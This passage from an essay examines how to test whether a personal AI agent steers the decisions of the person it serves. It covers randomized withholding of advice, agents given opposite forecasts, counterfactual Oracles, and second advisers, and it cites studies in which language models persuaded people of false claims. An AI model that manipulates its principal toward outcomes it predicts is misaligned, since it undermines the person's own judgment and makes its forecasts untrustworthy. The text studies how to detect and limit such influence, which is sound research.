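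This test suits the view that the right standard is what the principal would have concluded without the agent, because the unguided group provides an estimate of that. Someone who cares about how people reach their conclusions would still want to know what the agent did to produce the gap between the groups.

### When guidance carries over

The comparison assumes that guidance on one question doesn't affect the answers to others. But if the agent has spent a year teaching Mara to put her career first, she will bring that lesson to the questions it leaves alone. Her unguided conclusions will then match its forecasts more often, and the gap between guided and unguided questions will understate the agent's influence.

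There is some evidence of such spillover. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a language model argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Participants' belief in conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed moved in the same direction.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, call this kind of carry-over a *skilling effect*. It is the difference between how people decide without help after a period of being helped and how they decide if they have never had help. Suppose that people who had never had an agent would match its forecasts only 30% of the time. Then 15 of the 45 points in the unguided group are carry-over, and the full effect of guidance is

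40 + 15 = 55 points.

Randomizing each decision can understate the effect even without carry-over into unguided decisions. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, people follow an algorithm more readily the more often they have recently used it. If constant use would eventually add 20 points to how often they follow it, a trial that offers help on half of all decisions would measure only about 10 of those, because its participants never become fully used to the help. Of the 274 randomized trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people adapt to repeated use.

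They propose randomizing people instead of single decisions. Some people always have help, some never do, and others start or stop at staggered times. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who never started shows how much of the help's effect persists after it ends. A study of personal agents would need to recruit people before they have one.

This design needs many participants. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing reliance, it estimated the overall effect more accurately than the simpler design only with at least about 175 people if past exposure mattered a great deal, or at least about 3,700 if it mattered little. They also assume that the algorithm stays fixed and gives everyone the same kind of recommendation. A personal agent learns about its principal while she gets used to it, and they leave that case to future work.

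Carry-over can also weaken the unguided answers. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments in which people solved fraction problems with an AI assistant and then continued without it. They did worse alone than people who had never had the assistant. If Mara similarly lost practice at thinking decisions through, her unguided conclusions might be hasty and a poor standard for judging the guided ones.

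### Agents with opposite forecasts

Another test is to give otherwise identical agents opposite forecasts. Suppose 200 people are as torn as Mara. Half are randomly assigned an agent that expects them to leave, and the other half get one that expects them to stay. Each agent helps its principal reflect. A year later, 85% of each group endorse what they did and how the agent helped.

So at most 15% of people would have withheld endorsement from the first agent, and at most 15% from the second. That leaves at least 70%, allowing for sampling error, who would have endorsed whichever agent they got. If only one of the two forecasts was right for each person, the likelihood ratio of their endorsement is at most 1.43, compared with 3 in the earlier example without steering.

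The sign of persuasion is a high endorsement rate in both groups, not just an equal one. If half of each group endorsed, each person might have approved only of the agent that was right about them, which would make endorsement excellent evidence that an agent was right.

Experiments on factual questions suggest that arguments for opposite conclusions can be about equally persuasive. In the first study by Costello and colleagues, with 1,092 participants, a model arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and one arguing against lowered it by 12.1. The two shifts did not differ significantly in size, although about nine in ten of the theories were false. Participants also thought the model arguing for the theory had better arguments.

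The true side had some advantage. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When the researchers told a model to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points, while the fall stayed at 11. A test of personal agents should therefore require both sides to tell the truth. Even then, the right side might not have an advantage in Mara's case, because there are many true arguments for both leaving and staying.

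Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used questions about subjects such as physics and probability. In their first experiment, a model argued against each participant's answer to a question they had been unsure about. It won over 76% of participants when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that was not significant. Across the experiments, the truth had an advantage only when people were already very confident. This is discouraging because it suggests that the truth may have no advantage with people as torn as those in the invented trial.

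Participants learned to rely less on an adviser that was always wrong, but only if they saw the correct answers afterwards. Without that feedback, which Mara will never get about the workshop, such an adviser still persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right.

The closest experiment on people's own choices is the five-round version of the two-box game, in which Naito and Shirado randomly assigned each participant to keep getting one of two opposite predictions. The two groups' behavior diverged, and foresight can't explain the difference because the predictions were assigned at random.

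With agents that talk to people, the test would apply Carlsmith's suspicion of persuasion that works regardless of its content, so it is mainly useful to those who think endorsement must come about in the right way. A defender of later endorsement could accept the result and say that both agents served their principals. Someone who doubts that there is a settled idealized self could say that the questions were open, in which case neither agent should have claimed to know the answer.

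The test is also hard to justify for large decisions, because it deliberately gives some people a forecast that is wrong for them. Researchers could use small, reversible choices, such as how to spend a free weekend, and pair similar ones so that each person faces both kinds of agent. But the results may not apply to large decisions, since an agent that can talk someone into a hiking trip may not be able to talk her into selling her father's workshop.

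### Separating the predictor from the adviser

Mara's agent both forecasts her conclusion and helps her reach it. A different design uses a separate system for each job and scores the forecasts only on questions where nobody guided her.

The idea comes from work on *Oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that a very capable Oracle would choose answers for their effect on the reader. In their *counterfactual Oracle*, a random event occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later compares it with what happened. The reward is

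I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stayed hidden and 0 if people could read it, F is the outcome, o is the Oracle's answer, and S is a score for accuracy, such as −(F − o)². The Oracle does best by giving the outcome it would expect if nobody read its answer. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains why this works. Whenever the system would gain by influencing the world, its answer goes unread, and whenever people read the answer, the system gains nothing.

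Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If people saw the Oracle's forecast, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The Oracle trained only on hidden forecasts, so it learned to predict what each company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. For a company that would earn 6, it would forecast 6, and the company would earn 7.8 once people read the forecast. An ordinary forecaster that kept retraining on published forecasts would settle at 10.5 for the same company, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Its forecasts would then match actual profits, so it would look more accurate than the Oracle whenever people read the forecasts.

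According to *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), the same approach should work for many other incentive problems. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the approach is closely related to defining an agent's goal by what would have happened if nobody had turned the agent on.

The predictor would never talk to Mara, and the adviser would never see the predictor's forecasts. The adviser would stay out of her thinking on a small random share of questions, and only those questions would count toward the predictor's score. The predictor would then have no incentive to change her and no way to do so.

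This arrangement could also help with a one-time decision. Suppose the predictor has a good record on unguided questions and puts Mara's unguided conclusion about the workshop at 0.35. If she reaches 0.8 after six weeks with the adviser, the difference of 0.45 is an estimate of how far the adviser moved her. The view based on her unsteered conclusion requires an estimate from a system with no stake in the answer, and the predictor has none. The estimate wouldn't settle whether the adviser moved her by fair means or whether she had only one sound conclusion to reach.

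Separating the forecaster from the adviser can fail if both use the same underlying model and read the same messages. The adviser may then make the same prediction without seeing the forecast, and training could still reward it for making that prediction come true. The adviser's score therefore shouldn't depend on what the principal concludes or whether she approves.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second Oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. Mara could cause the same problem by taking an unguided question to another chatbot, because the predictor would then learn what she concludes with that chatbot's help.

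### Reconsidering with a different adviser

Mara could also go over the decision again some months later with someone else, without her agent involved. The new adviser would get the facts, including the neighbor's offer, but not the agent's forecast or its account of her grief. This would test whether she still endorses the decision after a conversation the agent didn't shape.

A second conversation can undo the effect of the first. After Costello and colleagues' model had argued for a conspiracy theory, another AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. This is encouraging for people misled about facts, but it doesn't show that the second adviser is neutral. If Mara changed her mind after talking to a new adviser, it might have freed her from the agent's influence or steered her itself.

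It would help to add a comparison group of people who have never talked with an agent and see only the second adviser. If the people an agent had guided reached the same conclusions as this group, the agent's influence had probably worn off or the second conversation had removed it. Otherwise, some of it remained. The comparison is much more useful before anyone sells a workshop than afterwards, when people's circumstances have also changed.

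A second opinion adds little if it comes from a near copy of the first adviser. Suppose each adviser approves of 90% of good decisions and 30% of bad ones. If they judge independently, both approve of 81% of good decisions and 9% of bad ones, so a good decision is nine times as likely as a bad one to get both approvals. If the second adviser always repeats the first, it is only three times as likely, the same as with one adviser.

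Advisers built alike are unlikely to be independent. All twelve of Fell's personal agents supported cheaper energy tariffs for people who struggle with their bills, although not all the people they represented did. Whenever an agent and its principal took opposite sides on one question about slowing the charging of electric cars, the agent was in favor and the person against. Another agent of this kind would probably have made the same mistake. Using advisers from different AI companies may not be enough, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all shifted people's values in nearly the same direction in the earlier experiment. Researchers could test whether two advisers are independent by measuring how often they are wrong about the same unguided questions.

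Agreement between advisers may also pressure the principal. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reviews evidence that people conform more to robots when a task is uncertain, such as judging emotions, though one study suggests that users don't treat agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability. Mara should write down her own view before hearing whether the second adviser agrees with the first. Her brother might be a better second adviser than another AI, if he hasn't already relied on her agent's account of what she wants.

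An endorsement that survives this test comes close to what defenders of stable, informed endorsement ask for, and it partly meets Christman's requirement that a person's acceptance hold up under a variety of conditions. The test can't show what Mara would have concluded without the agent. If some questions have several sound answers, a change of mind also doesn't necessarily mean that either adviser did anything wrong.

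### What the tests cost

Withholding guidance means withholding some good advice. In the abstention study, the AI's recommendations were always correct, so participants lost correct advice each time it randomly stayed silent. That is tolerable in an experiment, but a personal agent shouldn't randomly keep quiet about a medical risk or a deadline. It could always pass on urgent facts and serious options, such as the neighbor's offer, and randomly withhold only its questions, its emphasis and its interpretation of her feelings. The test would then miss any influence the agent has through the facts it reports.

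Large decisions are also too rare to test on one person. With ten questions in each group instead of a hundred, the same 40-point gap would have an interval of roughly 2 to 78 points. Pooling data from many principals narrows the interval, but the result then describes the agent's average influence, and Mara may be easier or harder to steer than most. She will sell the workshop only once, so at most, the agent's record on other decisions and with other people can give her some reason to trust it.

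Someone who has had an agent since childhood may have no period without its guidance to compare with, and switching the agent off wouldn't undo its influence. The better comparison is with people who haven't started using one. A company could set this up by giving randomly chosen new customers an agent that, for the first year, runs errands but offers no advice. Even this comparison becomes harder as agents spread. Wang and Baiocchi's method assumes that help given to one person doesn't affect another's decisions. Once Mara's brother and friends have their own agents, they will pass some of the agents' advice on to her, even in weeks when hers gives none.
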